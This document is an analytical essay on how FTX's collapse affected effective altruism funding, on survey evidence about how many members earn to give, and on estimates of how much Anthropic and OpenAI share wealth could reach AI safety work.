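People who had already received their money also risked losing it. The managers of a bankrupt company's estate can try to recover payments the company made before it failed, known as clawbacks. FTX's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 charitable donations. According to Open Philanthropy on the Effective Altruism Forum, a court-appointed examiner reported in 2024 that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court. The lawyers had concluded that the smallest gifts weren't worth pursuing, but many people with grants of less than $50,000 had still received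 letters.

Effective Ventures, then 80,000 Hours' parent organisation, paid the FTX estate $26.8 million, the same amount it had received from FTX in 2022. A law firm it hired found no evidence that anyone at Effective Ventures had known about the fraud. BERI, a charity that supports research on existential risks, also returned all its FTX money.

It is much harder to say how many people had left paid jobs for work that then lost its funding. The American Bankruptcy Institute's website (ABI, 2023) summarised a Reuters report on academics who never received promised grants and others who tried to repay theirs before anyone could order them to. These are individual cases, and reporters were less likely to cover people who found new funding quickly.

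After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy invited applications from people whose FTX grants had never arrived or who wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors. It gave the University of Maryland $350,000, for example, for research on how neural networks generalise. It recommended a total of $753,162 to help individuals change careers after the collapse, which would be enough for about 30 people at $25,000 each. The number of stranded workers could be several times higher, since the total excludes anyone who didn't apply, was turned down or went straight back to industry.

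Kaufman kept his new job, but a reader who followed his reasoning and joined a project that depended on the Future Fund could have been out of work by Christmas.

### The higher bar

Karnofsky announced on 10 November 2022 that Open Philanthropy would pause most new longtermist funding commitments. Longtermist grants aim to protect humanity's long-term future, which at Open Philanthropy meant funding work on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of effective altruism. He expected to raise the standard for funding because the Future Fund's grantees would now be asking Open Philanthropy for money, Meta's share price had fallen, and the number of people and projects seeking money had been growing for some time.

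To set the new bar, staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants they had made in the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX's funders, and considered how far down the list they could afford to go. In January 2023, Karnofsky reported in Open Philanthropy's *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* that about 40 percent of Open Philanthropy's own grants, by dollar value, would still have qualified outright. Another 30 percent would have qualified under certain conditions, for instance if they took little time to investigate. He thought 55 percent was a reasonable overall estimate of the share that would have met the new bar.

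This is the best available measure of how much harder it became to get funding, although it came from a quick exercise that relied heavily on intuition. It also can't separate the effect of FTX's collapse from the effect of Meta's share price, and it doesn't mean that the field received less money in total. Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's longtermist giving to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now lacked a funder.

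Open Philanthropy could also have chosen to spend faster. Karnofsky wrote that under the new bar, its spending could roughly double before it was on course to use up its capital in about 20 years. By his figures, with a 5 percent return, that would take about 8 percent of the capital a year, which implies that Open Philanthropy was planning to spend about 4 percent. Because that is less than the return, the money would never run out. Todd's overhang still existed, but the donors who held it were not planning to spend it soon.

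Readers of the first announcement disagreed about whether other funders should replace FTX's money. One argued that additional money would do an unusual amount of good because the people, the ideas and the means of vetting them were still there. Another replied that FTX's support didn't prove a project was worthwhile, and suggested paying people in weaker projects for three months while they looked for something else. Karnofsky held back because he expected good opportunities to grow faster than the available money over the next few years. Sempere doubted that Open Philanthropy's staff had time to assess another $100 million of grants a year.

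### What 80,000 Hours changed

80,000 Hours first responded with a short statement, *Regarding the collapse of FTX* (2022). Staff said they were leaving up old discussions of Bankman-Fried, such as Todd's 2021 estimate, where transparency seemed to require it. They removed their links to the Future Fund at the end of November.

On 12 May 2023, 80,000 Hours published a list of the changes it had made to its advice. It had made Bankman-Fried the cautionary example in its guide to earning to give, where it also put more emphasis on harm and corruption and expressed more scepticism about trying to get extremely rich. In its articles on ambition and risk, it told readers to limit the downsides, for themselves and for the world, before pursuing the upsides. Staff cut back on language about doing "the most good" and urged readers to respect other values and avoid anything that seems very wrong by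 ordinary moral standards. They thought it plausible that Bankman-Fried's willingness to maximise a single goal had contributed to FTX's collapse. They also began to vet the people they featured more carefully and put slightly less emphasis on getting involved with effective altruism.

Only one change concerned the supply of money. 80,000 Hours had listed founding a new project as a priority path, but moved it to a list of options that are valuable but especially competitive. It did this partly because of the loss of FTX, and partly because so many people had recently started projects that one more was probably worth less. This reversed much of the advice of 2021 and 2022, when founders were among the people the movement needed most.

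Nothing on the list reversed Todd's conclusion that ordinary donations had become less valuable, even though FTX's money had been a large part of his evidence. The readers most likely to benefit from a correction had good salaries and no prospect of a fortune, and Todd had encouraged them to consider switching.

The revised 80,000 Hours guide says that the dangers of power are not a big concern for people who earn to give as accountants, engineers or doctors. Somebody trying to become a billionaire, however, will be tempted to behave unethically to protect the fortune, and will have a great deal of influence to misuse. The guide recommends that they find advisers willing to stand up to them, set up formal corporate governance, and plan early for other people to help decide where the money goes. These measures should help an honest founder whose judgement slips, but a dishonest founder can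 get around them by appointing friends to the board.

80,000 Hours is still unsure how strongly to recommend the ambitious version of earning to give. It points out that some paths let people donate hundreds of times more than others, and that politicians and the heads of large organisations face the same temptations. If every altruist avoided such positions, people who cared less about the consequences would fill them.

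### The renewed case for ordinary donors

The shortage was clearest at small funders. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many of the small grants that let people try out AI safety research, received 211 applications in 2020 and 878 in the year to March 2023. Money had become scarce while people attracted by the boom were still arriving, as in the last row of the earlier funding shock example.

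At the end of August 2023, EA Funds (2023), which runs the fund, publicly appealed for donations. The fund wanted to spend $6.2 million over six months and expected about $700,000 from individual donors. Open Philanthropy, which had supplied 40 percent of the fund's money in 2022, had replaced its guaranteed grants with an offer to give $2 for every $1 that others gave, up to $3.5 million. With the match, the expected donations would come to $2.1 million, which was $4.1 million short. The fund asked individuals for about $2 million more.

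Oliver Habryka, one of the fund's managers, thought that the next $1.3 million, including matching funds, would pay for some of the best grants available in his time as a grantmaker. Many applicants had just finished a training programme in alignment research and needed money to continue. Lawrence Chan, another manager, wanted to fund between a third and a half of a batch of AI safety applications, far more than the fund could afford. Both were raising money for their own fund, but Habryka also wrote that he had reservations about it and was unsure whether it could use more than about $2 million well.

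The gap was tiny compared with the fortunes in Todd's table. Sixteen donors giving $125,000 each could have covered the fund's request, and software engineers can give that much. The gap also closed quickly. By 13 September the fund had raised about $1.1 million in donations and credible promises, worth $3.3 million with the match, and one of its managers no longer considered it very short of money for the next six months. A second fund in the same appeal, which supported the growth of effective altruism, had more trouble. In December, EA Funds reported that this fund had claimed only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match and would probably miss the deadline at the end of January 2024.

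The 2024 survey of leaders also supports the case for giving by ordinary donors. The average gap in value it found between the first and second choice for a junior post was less than Kaufman used to donate in a year. The gap for a senior post was several times his yearly donations, so people who could get one of those jobs still had a strong reason to take it.

This case for earning to give is more modest than the one MacAskill made in 2013. The loss of FTX only returned money per member to about its 2015 level, when 80,000 Hours was already turning towards direct work. The timing of a gift could matter as much as the choice of career. A $50,000 gift to the Long-Term Future Fund in September 2023 brought the fund $150,000 because it was matched two to one, but the matching money had run out by Christmas.

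## How many effective altruists earn to give?

About 15 percent of people who took the effective altruism movement's survey in December 2024 said earning to give was their main strategy for having an impact. The figure was 10 percent in the previous survey, which opened eleven days before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In 2015, MacAskill and his colleagues recommended that about 15 percent of graduates who would consider any career should earn to give.

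Only these two editions of the EA Survey have directly comparable figures. Volunteers started the survey in 2014, and the research organisation Rethink Priorities now runs it. *Effective Altruism Survey*, an index of its results, lists eight full editions, the latest from 2024. The table covers seven of them.

| Edition | Respondents | What they were describing | Earning to give | Comparable with the row above? |
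|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 628 | Career they were aiming for, one answer each | 34% | |
| 2015 | 2,352 | Career plan | At least 13% (316 people) | Roughly |
| 2017 | At least 1,019 | Career plan | At most 40% (405 people) | Roughly |
| 2019 | 1,877 | "Which broad career path(s) are you planning to follow?", any number of answers | 38% | No, several answers allowed |
| 2020 | Over 1,600 | Current career | About 15% | No, current work instead of plans |
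| 2022 | 3,567 | Main strategy for impact in their career | 10% | No, strategy instead of current work |
| 2024 | 2,078 | Main strategy for impact in their career | 15% | Yes |

A change in the question's wording could account for most of the table's apparent drop after 2019. In 2019, 709 people selected earning to give, but only 283 of them, or 15 percent of everyone who answered, selected nothing else. Another 219 of the 709 also planned to work at an effective altruist organisation. In 2020 the question was about current careers, which left out students who planned to earn to give after graduating.

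The figures for 2015 and 2017 are limits because the available counts come from analyses of donations. The 316 people in 2015 were 13 percent of all the effective altruists in .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, but some of the others probably skipped the question about careers. Even the 34 percent for 2014 depends on who answered. Hurford, Reese and colleagues, in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, counted 214 people aiming to earn to give among the 628 who named a career. Another 185 left the question blank, and if none of them planned to earn to give, the share was 26 percent. (Hurford is Wildeford's former surname.)

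### What counts as earning to give?

The survey's organisers have let respondents decide what "earning to give" means. In one edition, a typical non-student who chose it had an income of $70,000 and donated $3,000, well short of the usual 20 to 50 percent of income.

80,000 Hours used a stricter definition in April 2014. It counted people who were involved in the movement, aimed for a high-earning career, planned to give away more than 10 percent of their income and cared about how effectively their donations were used. In *How much do people pursuing earning to give actually give?*, it estimated that at least 100 people met this definition, or 5 to 10 percent of the active movement. The survey that produced the 34 percent figure opened a month later. The movement can hardly have changed in a month, so the gap must come mainly from the definition and from who answered.

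Some people who pledge a tenth of their income probably call this earning to give, even if they would have had the same job anyway. Tremlett (2025), in *Debate*, suggested that the 15 percent for 2024 includes pledgers who aren't trying to maximise their earnings. Few pledgers give much more than a tenth. In March 2014, only about 35 of Giving What We Can's 457 members had promised more than 20 percent or taken its stricter pledge.

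Counting earning-to-give careers can also miss people who do good mainly by donating. When respondents in 2024 described their main approach to doing good, 26.5 percent chose effective giving. Even if everyone with an earning-to-give career was in that group, about 11 percent of respondents relied mainly on donations without describing their career as earning to give. An accountant who loves accounting and gives away a third of her salary could reasonably say that she is earning to give or that she isn't.

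MacAskill reported in 2016 that about 10 percent of EA Global attendees had long-term plans to earn to give, a lower share than in most of the surveys. Conference attendees tend to be more involved than survey respondents, and more involved members earn to give less often. The closest comparison in the later surveys is with highly engaged respondents, of whom 5.7 percent chose earning to give in 2022 and 9.8 percent in 2024.

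### How much do they donate?

Rethink Priorities dropped the donation questions from its survey after 2020, partly to save space and partly because people are sensitive about their finances. In the 2020 survey, the median person who was earning to give had donated $2,000, or 4.6 percent of income. It would take more than 60 donations of that size to match the $125,000 that Kaufman could give from his job at Google.

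People earning to give made up 15 percent of respondents, but only about 30 percent of them had donated at least a tenth of their income. So about one respondent in 22 was both earning to give and donating that much. The share giving 20 percent or more, as "earning to give" usually implies, must have been smaller.

Thirteen percent of the group had given nothing, while 21 percent had given at least $20,000. Those who joined the movement between 2009 and 2014 had a median donation of around $20,000, about a fifth of their income, which is much closer to the textbook description of earning to give. That is partly because people who gave up on the idea had left the group.

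Saving explains some of the small gifts. Thomas divided the non-students who planned to earn to give by whether they thought it better to act now or to invest and act later. In 2016 the median donation was $4,510 among those who favored acting now and $712 among those who favored waiting. *ea donations* quotes the same comparison for 2014, when the medians were $1,933 and $131. But even $4,510 is less than a tenth of a $50,000 salary, and neither survey shows how much the people who were waiting had saved.

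The totals look much healthier than the medians:

| Year of donations | Total reported | Mean | Median | Share from people planning to earn to give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | $5.2 million | $8,906 | $450 | – |
| 2014 | $6.8 million | – | $330 | 40% |
| 2015 | $6.6 million | $6,498 | $250 | 63% |
| 2016 | $9.8 million | $9,510 | $655 | 57% |
| 2018 | $16.1 million | – | $684 | – |

In 2013 the mean donation was about 20 times the median. A gift of $8,700 was enough to put a respondent in the top tenth, so roughly nine in ten gave less than the mean. One person gave $2 million, 38 percent of the total. By 2018 the survey had more large donors, but donations were no more evenly spread. Rethink Priorities found that 1.3 percent of donors gave 57 percent of the money.

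The mean also overstates typical giving as a share of income. The median respondent gave 3.2 percent in 2018. Rethink Charity calculated a mean of 9.4 percent for 2019, although most members were not keeping a pledge to give a tenth.

One of the 2014 survey's figures on donors can't be right. Hurford and colleagues counted 106 people who earned at least $60,000 and gave away 10 percent, but they also reported that only 84 respondents earning more than $10,000 had given that share. The $9,500 average gift in Wildeford's 2015 argument seems to come from dividing about $1 million by 106. If 84 or fewer such donors gave the same total, their average gift was at least $11,900, and it would have taken fewer of them to fund each charity worker.

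### Why a headcount says little about money

80,000 Hours randomly sampled ten of the 39 people who were pursuing earning to give and whose plans it believed it had changed. Together, the ten had donated about £255,000 over three years. One of them, a worker at a proprietary trading firm, had given £197,000 of this. The median was £1,310. Without the trader, the sample mean would have been about £6,400 instead of £25,500, and an estimate of the other 29 people's donations based on it would have been about a quarter as large.

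80,000 Hours also profiled some of its most promising future donors, including Sam Bankman-Fried, then a physics student at MIT who had donated nothing so far. He expected to give about $100,000 over the next three years, and then roughly $1 million a year if he didn't burn out. By September 2022 his Future Fund had awarded $160 million, some 30 times what all the respondents to the 2014 survey had reported giving in a year. A count of people earning to give would not reflect this increase, since he would be one person in both years.

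People who earn to give also supply a small part of the movement's money. In early 2020, Todd estimated the movement's funding at $420 million a year. About 60 percent came through Open Philanthropy and 20 percent from GiveWell's other donors, according to 80,000 Hours. Survey respondents gave $16.1 million in 2018, less than 4 percent of Todd's estimate. People in earning-to-give careers accounted for nearly half of the donations reported in the 2020 survey. If their share was similar in 2018, they provided about 2 percent of the movement's money.

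The survey misses many donors. Todd guessed that about 40 percent of the people working at the movement's organisations had responded in 2019. If donors responded at the same rate, those earning to give provided nearly 5 percent. On either figure, doubling their number, with gifts of the same size, would have added less money than a 10 percent increase in Open Philanthropy's giving.

The demographic reports for 2022 and 2024 break down earning to give by gender, ethnicity and engagement, but not by the cause people rank first. The share who earn to give is probably lower among people who rank AI risk first, because the most involved members earn to give about half as often as the rest and, judging by the leaders' answers in 2018, are more inclined to support work on humanity's long-term future. This is a guess based on group averages.

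Even if we knew what share of effective altruists earn to give, we wouldn't know how much they gave to AI safety. In the 2014 survey, 332 people supported work on AI risk, but only 77 had donated to MIRI, while 211 had donated to the Against Malaria Foundation. Most of the ten people in 80,000 Hours' sample planned modest gifts, but the trader, who favoured effective altruist organisations and groups working on existential risks, expected to provide 86 percent of the money. A few donors like that could decide how much reaches AI safety, even if most people who earn to give care more about malaria.

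### Who answers the survey?

Nobody has a list of effective altruists to draw a random sample from. The 2014 survey team found respondents through Facebook groups, mailing lists, friends and LessWrong, a forum on rationality with many readers interested in AI. GiveWell and the Centre for Effective Altruism didn't distribute the survey. The team thought this was the best it could do, but two people who gave feedback on the report disagreed.

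Among non-students, the median income was $50,000 for respondents who found the survey through LessWrong and about $29,000 for those who found it through the movement's Facebook group. Advertising the survey more heavily on one site than the other could therefore change the number of respondents able to earn to give, even if nobody had changed careers.

People who give little may also be less likely to respond. LessWrong's 2013 survey included 432 readers who identified as effective altruists, and the median donation among the non-students was $50. The 2014 EA Survey reached readers of the same website, and their median was $1,000. Some of the difference may be due to changes in who identified with the movement, but a twentyfold gap is hard to explain without a large difference in who chose to answer.

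The team tried to check for bias by writing to 200 randomly chosen members of the Facebook group and offering them a chance to win $250. Only 28 replied. Hurford and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between them and the other Facebook respondents, but the sample was so small that even a gap of nearly 20 percentage points in the share of students wasn't significant.

New members lower the donation figures. The 2015 survey covered gifts made in 2014, but 37 percent of respondents had first become involved in 2015. The median donation was $1,500 among those who had joined by the end of 2013, compared with $330 among all respondents. The $330 median, which critics found embarrassing, therefore partly reflects what people gave before they had heard of effective altruism.

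The most important bias in the estimated share earning to give comes from engagement. In 2024, 21.4 percent of less engaged respondents chose earning to give, over twice the rate among the highly engaged. Rethink Priorities suspects that less engaged people are less likely to take the survey, which would make the overall figure too low. The two rates imply that about 55 percent of respondents were highly engaged. If only a third of effective altruists were highly engaged, which is closer to what Rethink Priorities estimated for 2019, the share earning to give would be between 17 and 18 percent, a modest correction. The share would be higher still if some high earners are too busy to take surveys, but nobody knows by how much.

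### Did the advice change anything?

The surveys can't show whether 80,000 Hours' shift toward recommending direct work in 2015 reduced earning to give. The uncertainty ranges for 2015 and 2017 are so wide that the share could have halved or risen slightly. MacAskill wrote in 2016 that people were already changing their plans, but he gave no figure from an earlier conference to compare with his 10 percent. Four years after the new advice, earning to give was still the most popular plan among survey respondents, one point ahead of working at an effective altruist organisation.

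The increase after FTX collapsed is much better documented. *EA Survey 2022* found that earning to give was the main strategy of 10.2 percent of respondents, and by 2024 the share was nearly 1.5 times as large. Samples this large make chance an unlikely explanation. A change in the mix of engaged and less engaged people doesn't explain the increase either, since the highly engaged made up about 55 percent of respondents in both surveys. The share rose from 5.7 to 9.8 percent among the highly engaged and from 15.7 to 21.4 percent among other respondents.

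The share of people who were undecided fell from 19.6 percent in 2022 to 14 percent in 2024. If those who made up their minds had chosen careers in the same proportions as everyone else in 2022, the share earning to give would have risen by less than one percentage point. This leaves about 4 points of the rise unexplained.

Yet the number of respondents earning to give didn't rise. Applying the percentages to the full samples gives about 365 in 2022 and 312 in 2024, while the number of other respondents fell from about 3,200 to under 1,800. The share earning to give could have grown because people took better-paid jobs after funding became scarce, or because people in other careers lost interest in the movement and stopped filling in its surveys. Researchers tried to match respondents across the two surveys, but couldn't find about three quarters of the 2022 group in the 2024 data. They used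 the matched respondents to study changes in political views. Comparing these respondents' careers would show how many of them had switched.

Even if many did switch, 80,000 Hours can't take much of the credit. After FTX, it revised its advice to be warier of ambitious earning to give, and it didn't tell ordinary professionals to return to earning to give. Donors could see without its advice that the Long-Term Future Fund and others were short of money. The median age of respondents also rose from 25 in 2014 to 31 in 2024, and more of them had full-time jobs. Some people who planned in 2022 to earn to give later may simply have started earning.

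None of these figures reflect the 2025 calls to return to earning to give. Tremlett's debate on whether enough effective altruists were earning to give took place in July 2025, seven months after the latest survey opened, and started from that survey's figure of 15 percent.

The most direct evidence on the effect of advice is still the 2014 sample, because 80,000 Hours asked the ten donors how much of their giving they owed to the organisation. They credited it with about £64,000 of what they had given so far, and the trader accounted for 92 percent of that. He had consulted the future founders of 80,000 Hours as a student in 2011, before it officially existed, and received months of advice, though he had also taken advice from others. 80,000 Hours acknowledged that donors might exaggerate its influence to please it, and its best estimate for all 39 people was £50,000 over three years.

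## How much money from AI company shares could reach AI risk work?

Donors gave around $9 million to AI safety work in 2017. In 2025, Coefficient Giving alone gave over $400 million, and it planned to spend over $1 billion in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. Coefficient Giving supplied the 2025 figure, which it hadn't made public by August 2026. These figures imply that funding grew by an average of at least 60 percent a year from 2017 to 2025. 80,000 Hours guesses that philanthropic funding for AI safety totaled less than $5 billion up to the middle of 2026.

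Ordinary donors account for little of the money that could reach AI risk work. The founders and staff of AI companies could give far more, because their shares have become very valuable. According to 80,000 Hours, hundreds of people at Anthropic and OpenAI are concerned about AI safety.

### The shares meant for charity

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026 at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Anthropic (2026) reported selling a final total of 1.127 billion shares in the offering. At that price, the sale raised $93.5 billion, more than any earlier listing. The charitable money would come from other shares, held by a new fund, employees and the founders.

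The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund holds 846.8 million shares, 5 percent of the company as it stood in June. At a price of about $95 a share, the news site TechCrunch estimated that employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion and that the company would match them with shares worth about $53 billion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) recalculated the total as the price fell. The seven founders have also pledged 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price.

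The table converts each commitment into a number of shares and shows their value, in billions of dollars, at five share prices. The stock closed at $87.64 on 23 November.

| | $40 | $83 (listing) | $87.64 (23 November) | $95 | $120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 34 | 70 | 74 | 80 | 102 |
| Employee pledges | 10 | 20 | 21 | 23 | 29 |
| Company match | 22 | 46 | 49 | 53 | 67 |
| Total without founders | 66 | 136 | 144 | 156 | 198 |
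| Founders' pledges | 54 | 112 | 118 | 128 | 162 |
| Total | 120 | 248 | 262 | 284 | 360 |

The commitments to charities add up to about 3 billion shares, so each $1 change in the share price changes their value by about $3 billion. The stock opened at $111.50 on its first day and was almost $24 lower by the end of its third. That drop cut the paper value of the commitments by about $71 billion, more than 14 times what philanthropists had ever given to AI safety.

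Anthropic's own total is a little higher. It said in October that roughly 20 percent of its shares, worth about $300 billion at the listing price, would go to the public good. It didn't say how much came from employees and how much from the founders. TechCrunch may have underestimated what employees have pledged, or Anthropic may have rounded up.

### A fund that the company still owns

The Public Benefit Fund is the largest commitment apart from the founders' pledges, but it may do little for independent work on AI risk. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the company keeps its safety research in-house because the research also has commercial value. Its suggestions for the fund are large donations to traditional nonprofits or payments to particular groups of people, and its main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic also promises that none of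 the fund's shares will pay for lobbying or political giving, which rules out some of the policy work that people worried about AI want to fund.

The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes Anthropic's pre-listing registration statement, under which Anthropic's board decides on payouts until it approves another arrangement. The board may donate the shares or sell them. Anthropic has not announced when payouts will start.

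The fund can also grow. Each time the share price rises 50 percent above the previous milestone, starting from the listing price, the board may, but doesn't have to, add shares worth up to 2 percent of the company. The price must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and its average over the ten days before the new shares are issued must also be above the milestone. The first milestone is $124.50. If the stock met it and the board added the full 2 percent, the fund would be worth about $150 billion, more than twice its value at the listing.

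### How the employee match works

About half of Anthropic's employees take part in its donation programme. The company gives three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving employees, and one for each share pledged by newer employees. A $1 million pledge therefore moves $4 million to charity if it comes from a longer-serving employee and $2 million if it comes from a newer one. TechCrunch's estimates imply an average match of 2.3 to one, so about two thirds of the pledged value must have come from longer-serving employees.

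Anthropic has 5,300 employees. If half of them pledged and nobody else did, the average pledge was worth $8.7 million at $95 a share. This average is probably as unrepresentative as those in the movement's surveys, because early employees own far more than people who joined last year. Former employees may also have pledged.

Anthropic pays the match in Class N shares. According to its *Form S-1* (2026), these have no vote but otherwise carry the same rights as ordinary shares, and they generally convert to ordinary shares when the holder sells them to an outsider. A charity can therefore expect to sell them at the same price as ordinary shares.

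Some of this money was already moving before the listing. Token Runner found that the match cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025, about 4 percent of its operating expenses. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reported that in February 2026 the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion in shares. Some donors have therefore had cash since then.

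### When could charities receive it?

After a listing, a lockup temporarily stops insiders from selling their shares, so that they don't flood the market. For most Anthropic shareholders it lasts up to 180 days, or until about 17 May 2027, though it could end sooner, after the company reports its first-quarter results. The founders face a lockup of up to 365 days, with an earlier release for some of their shares. AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) adds that many employees can't give away most of their shares before the spring either. Nonprofits therefore can't count on much money from the listing in the first half of 2027.

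Much of the employees' money will then go through donor-advised funds. The donor gets the tax deduction when she puts her shares into the account, but the law sets no deadline for paying the money out. Fortune (2026) put the total in American donor-advised funds at over $300 billion, with around a quarter paid out each year. At that rate, half of a deposit would still be in the account after almost two and a half years. Despite that average, some donors pay out nothing for a decade. Adam Nash runs Daffy, one of the firms that provide these accounts to Anthropic's staff. He expects the staff to give faster than earlier generations because they can see what AI is already doing. He may be right, but he has a commercial interest in promoting the accounts.

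The founders have made a much weaker commitment than employees whose shares are already in a donor-advised fund have. In its registration statement, Anthropic describes the founders' pledges as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much they will give each year, or to whom.

The record of earlier wealthy donors is some evidence of how well people keep such promises. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", though he expects a greater sense of urgency from AI donors. David Callahan of the magazine Inside Philanthropy told Transformer that very rich people tend to give modestly at first because they are busy. He expects the founders to follow through eventually, since they could hardly find another use for so much money. But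 eventual giving may come too late for AI risk work, because many of these donors think the problem will reach a critical point within a few years.

### The OpenAI Foundation and the Ransohoff estimate

The other large pool of AI wealth belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns part of OpenAI. Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, put its stake at 26 percent of the company, worth about $220 billion in May 2026. The foundation already owns these shares, so the money doesn't depend on individuals keeping their pledges to donate. But one board controls all of it, so how much goes to AI risk work depends on the board's priorities rather than those of employees.

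Nan Ransohoff, who heads work on public goods at the payments company Stripe, estimated that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's donors could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year across all causes once both companies had gone public. If about a tenth of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $4 billion to $10 billion a year. The upper figure is twice what philanthropists had given the field in its whole history.

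The estimate depends on how quickly donors spend. Ransohoff assumed that they would pay out around 10 percent of their charitable capital a year. A speaker in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* objected that rich people have tended to give only 1 or 1.5 percent a year, even after very public campaigns urging them to give more. At 1.5 percent, the $37 billion would shrink to $5.6 billion. The two rates aren't quite comparable, because the lower one seems to be a share of everything rich people own and the higher one a share of only the money they have set aside for charity. But the founders still own the shares they have pledged, so they could plausibly give at closer to the lower rate.

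Other causes are preparing to receive the money. Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* collects proposals for spending it on poor countries, including one titled *We Can Spend $50 Billion a Year Effectively*. The philosopher Peter Singer called the share listing a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. According to the US Treasury secretary, at least one Anthropic founder is about to donate to a government savings programme for American children.

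### From pledges to yearly spending

To get from a headline figure to a budget for AI risk work, one has to multiply four quantities:

Yearly spending on AI risk = value of the shares × proportion actually given × proportion paid out each year × proportion that goes to AI risk

Nobody knows the last three, but the evidence suggests limits for some of them. For employees, the high case uses the average payout of American donor-advised funds, 25 percent a year, and the low case uses 10 percent. For the founders, the payout ranges from the 1.5 percent in the Asterisk discussion to Ransohoff's 10 percent. The low case also assumes that they give only 20 percent of what they pledged, the share Todd assumed in 2021 when he discounted the pledges of Giving What We Can's members.

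The proportion going to AI risk is the hardest to guess. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of Coefficient Giving's grants have gone to other causes, even though it is the main funder of AI risk work. The high case therefore assumes that 40 percent of donations from Anthropic's employees and founders go to AI risk, and the low case assumes 10 percent. For the Public Benefit Fund and the OpenAI Foundation, the range is 1 to 10 percent. The low case prices Anthropic's shares at $40 and the high case at $120, and OpenAI's value changes in proportion. The middle case uses the price on 23 November and is a judgement, not an average.

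| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees and match | $32 billion × 80% × 10% × 10% = $256 million | $70 billion × 90% × 15% × 20% = $1.9 billion | $96 billion × 100% × 25% × 40% = $9.6 billion |
| Founders | $54 billion × 20% × 1.5% × 10% = $16 million | $118 billion × 50% × 4% × 20% = $470 million | $162 billion × 100% × 10% × 40% = $6.5 billion |
| Public Benefit Fund | $34 billion × 100% × 2% × 1% = $7 million | $74 billion × 100% × 5% × 3% = $110 million | $102 billion × 100% × 10% × 10% = $1.0 billion |
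| OpenAI Foundation | $100 billion × 100% × 2% × 1% = $20 million | $220 billion × 100% × 5% × 3% = $330 million | $300 billion × 100% × 10% × 10% = $3.0 billion |
| Total per year | $300 million | $2.8 billion | $20 billion |

The low total is less than Coefficient Giving spent on AI safety in 2025, and the high total is about twenty times what it planned to spend in 2026. Both are unlikely, because everything would have to go badly or well at once. But the middle figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction.

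Employees and the match supply most of the money in the low and middle cases and nearly half of it in the high case, though the founders have pledged far more. Employees have made firmer commitments than the founders and can start giving sooner. What a few thousand employees do with their donor-advised funds therefore matters more for forecasting the field's income than the $112 billion reported in the news.

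The share price also matters less than the daily coverage suggests. For employees, raising the price from $40 to $120 triples the amount that reaches AI risk work, but raising the portion that goes to AI risk from 10 to 40 percent quadruples it. For the founders, the amount varies nearly sevenfold across the range of payout rates alone.

The high case couldn't last long, because a donor-advised fund that pays out a quarter of its balance every year shrinks unless its investments grow by a third. At a steady share price and with no new pledges, the employees' $9.6 billion would fall to $7.2 billion in the second year and $5.4 billion in the third. With 10 percent payouts, the money would arrive more slowly but last longer.

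Before the last multiplication, the middle case comes to about $26 billion a year for all causes. That is below Ransohoff's lower figure, even though Anthropic has become much more valuable since she wrote. The middle case is lower because it assumes that donors pay out more slowly and that the founders give only half of what they promised. The high case comes to about $80 billion a year, which is within her range.

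Donors would also need someone to find projects to fund. Coefficient Giving's staff say they could give away more if they had more grantmakers, so a rise from $1 billion to almost $4 billion a year would be hard to manage quickly even if the donors were ready. Some groups also won't accept the money. METR, for example, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no donations from AI companies or their executives.

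Even the low case is large compared with what one person could donate by earning to give. Matching its $300 million would take 2,400 engineers each giving $125,000 a year, as Kaufman could. Matching the middle case's $2.8 billion would take more than 22,000. By the formula used earlier, adding that $2.8 billion to the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving planned for 2026 would nearly quadruple the dollar value of one more suitable person, if the number of such people stayed the same.

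### How earlier forecasts compare

In early December 2025, Kaufman argued that Anthropic's employees might soon give a great deal to the causes he supported, and that he should therefore give more before they did. People were then discussing a valuation of about $300 billion for the company. In the discussion that followed, one commenter used made-up inputs to estimate $7.5 billion in donations over 20 years. Another thought this much too high, since hardly anyone gives away half their money and the typical person who earns to give donates only about 5 percent of income. That commenter guessed $250 million to $1 billion in total, with perhaps $100 million in the first few years.

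A third participant pointed out that Anthropic had offered to match employees' pledges three to one, and correctly thought that far more than $1 billion must already have been set aside. The match cost Anthropic $541 million in 2025. Because it was at most three to one, employees must have put in at least $180 million of their own. By November 2026, their pledges were worth $21 billion and the match another $49 billion.

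Anthropic's rising value explains only part of the error. Employees' pledges now amount to about 1.35 percent of the company. If they had pledged that much by December 2025, the pledged shares would have been worth $4 billion at the valuation then under discussion, four times the top of the low forecast, even without the match. The forecaster had relied on what a typical donor gives, but the total depends on a few large donors.

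Pledged shares are not yet grants. If donors leave most of the money in their accounts, charities working on AI risk could still receive very little of it in the first few years.

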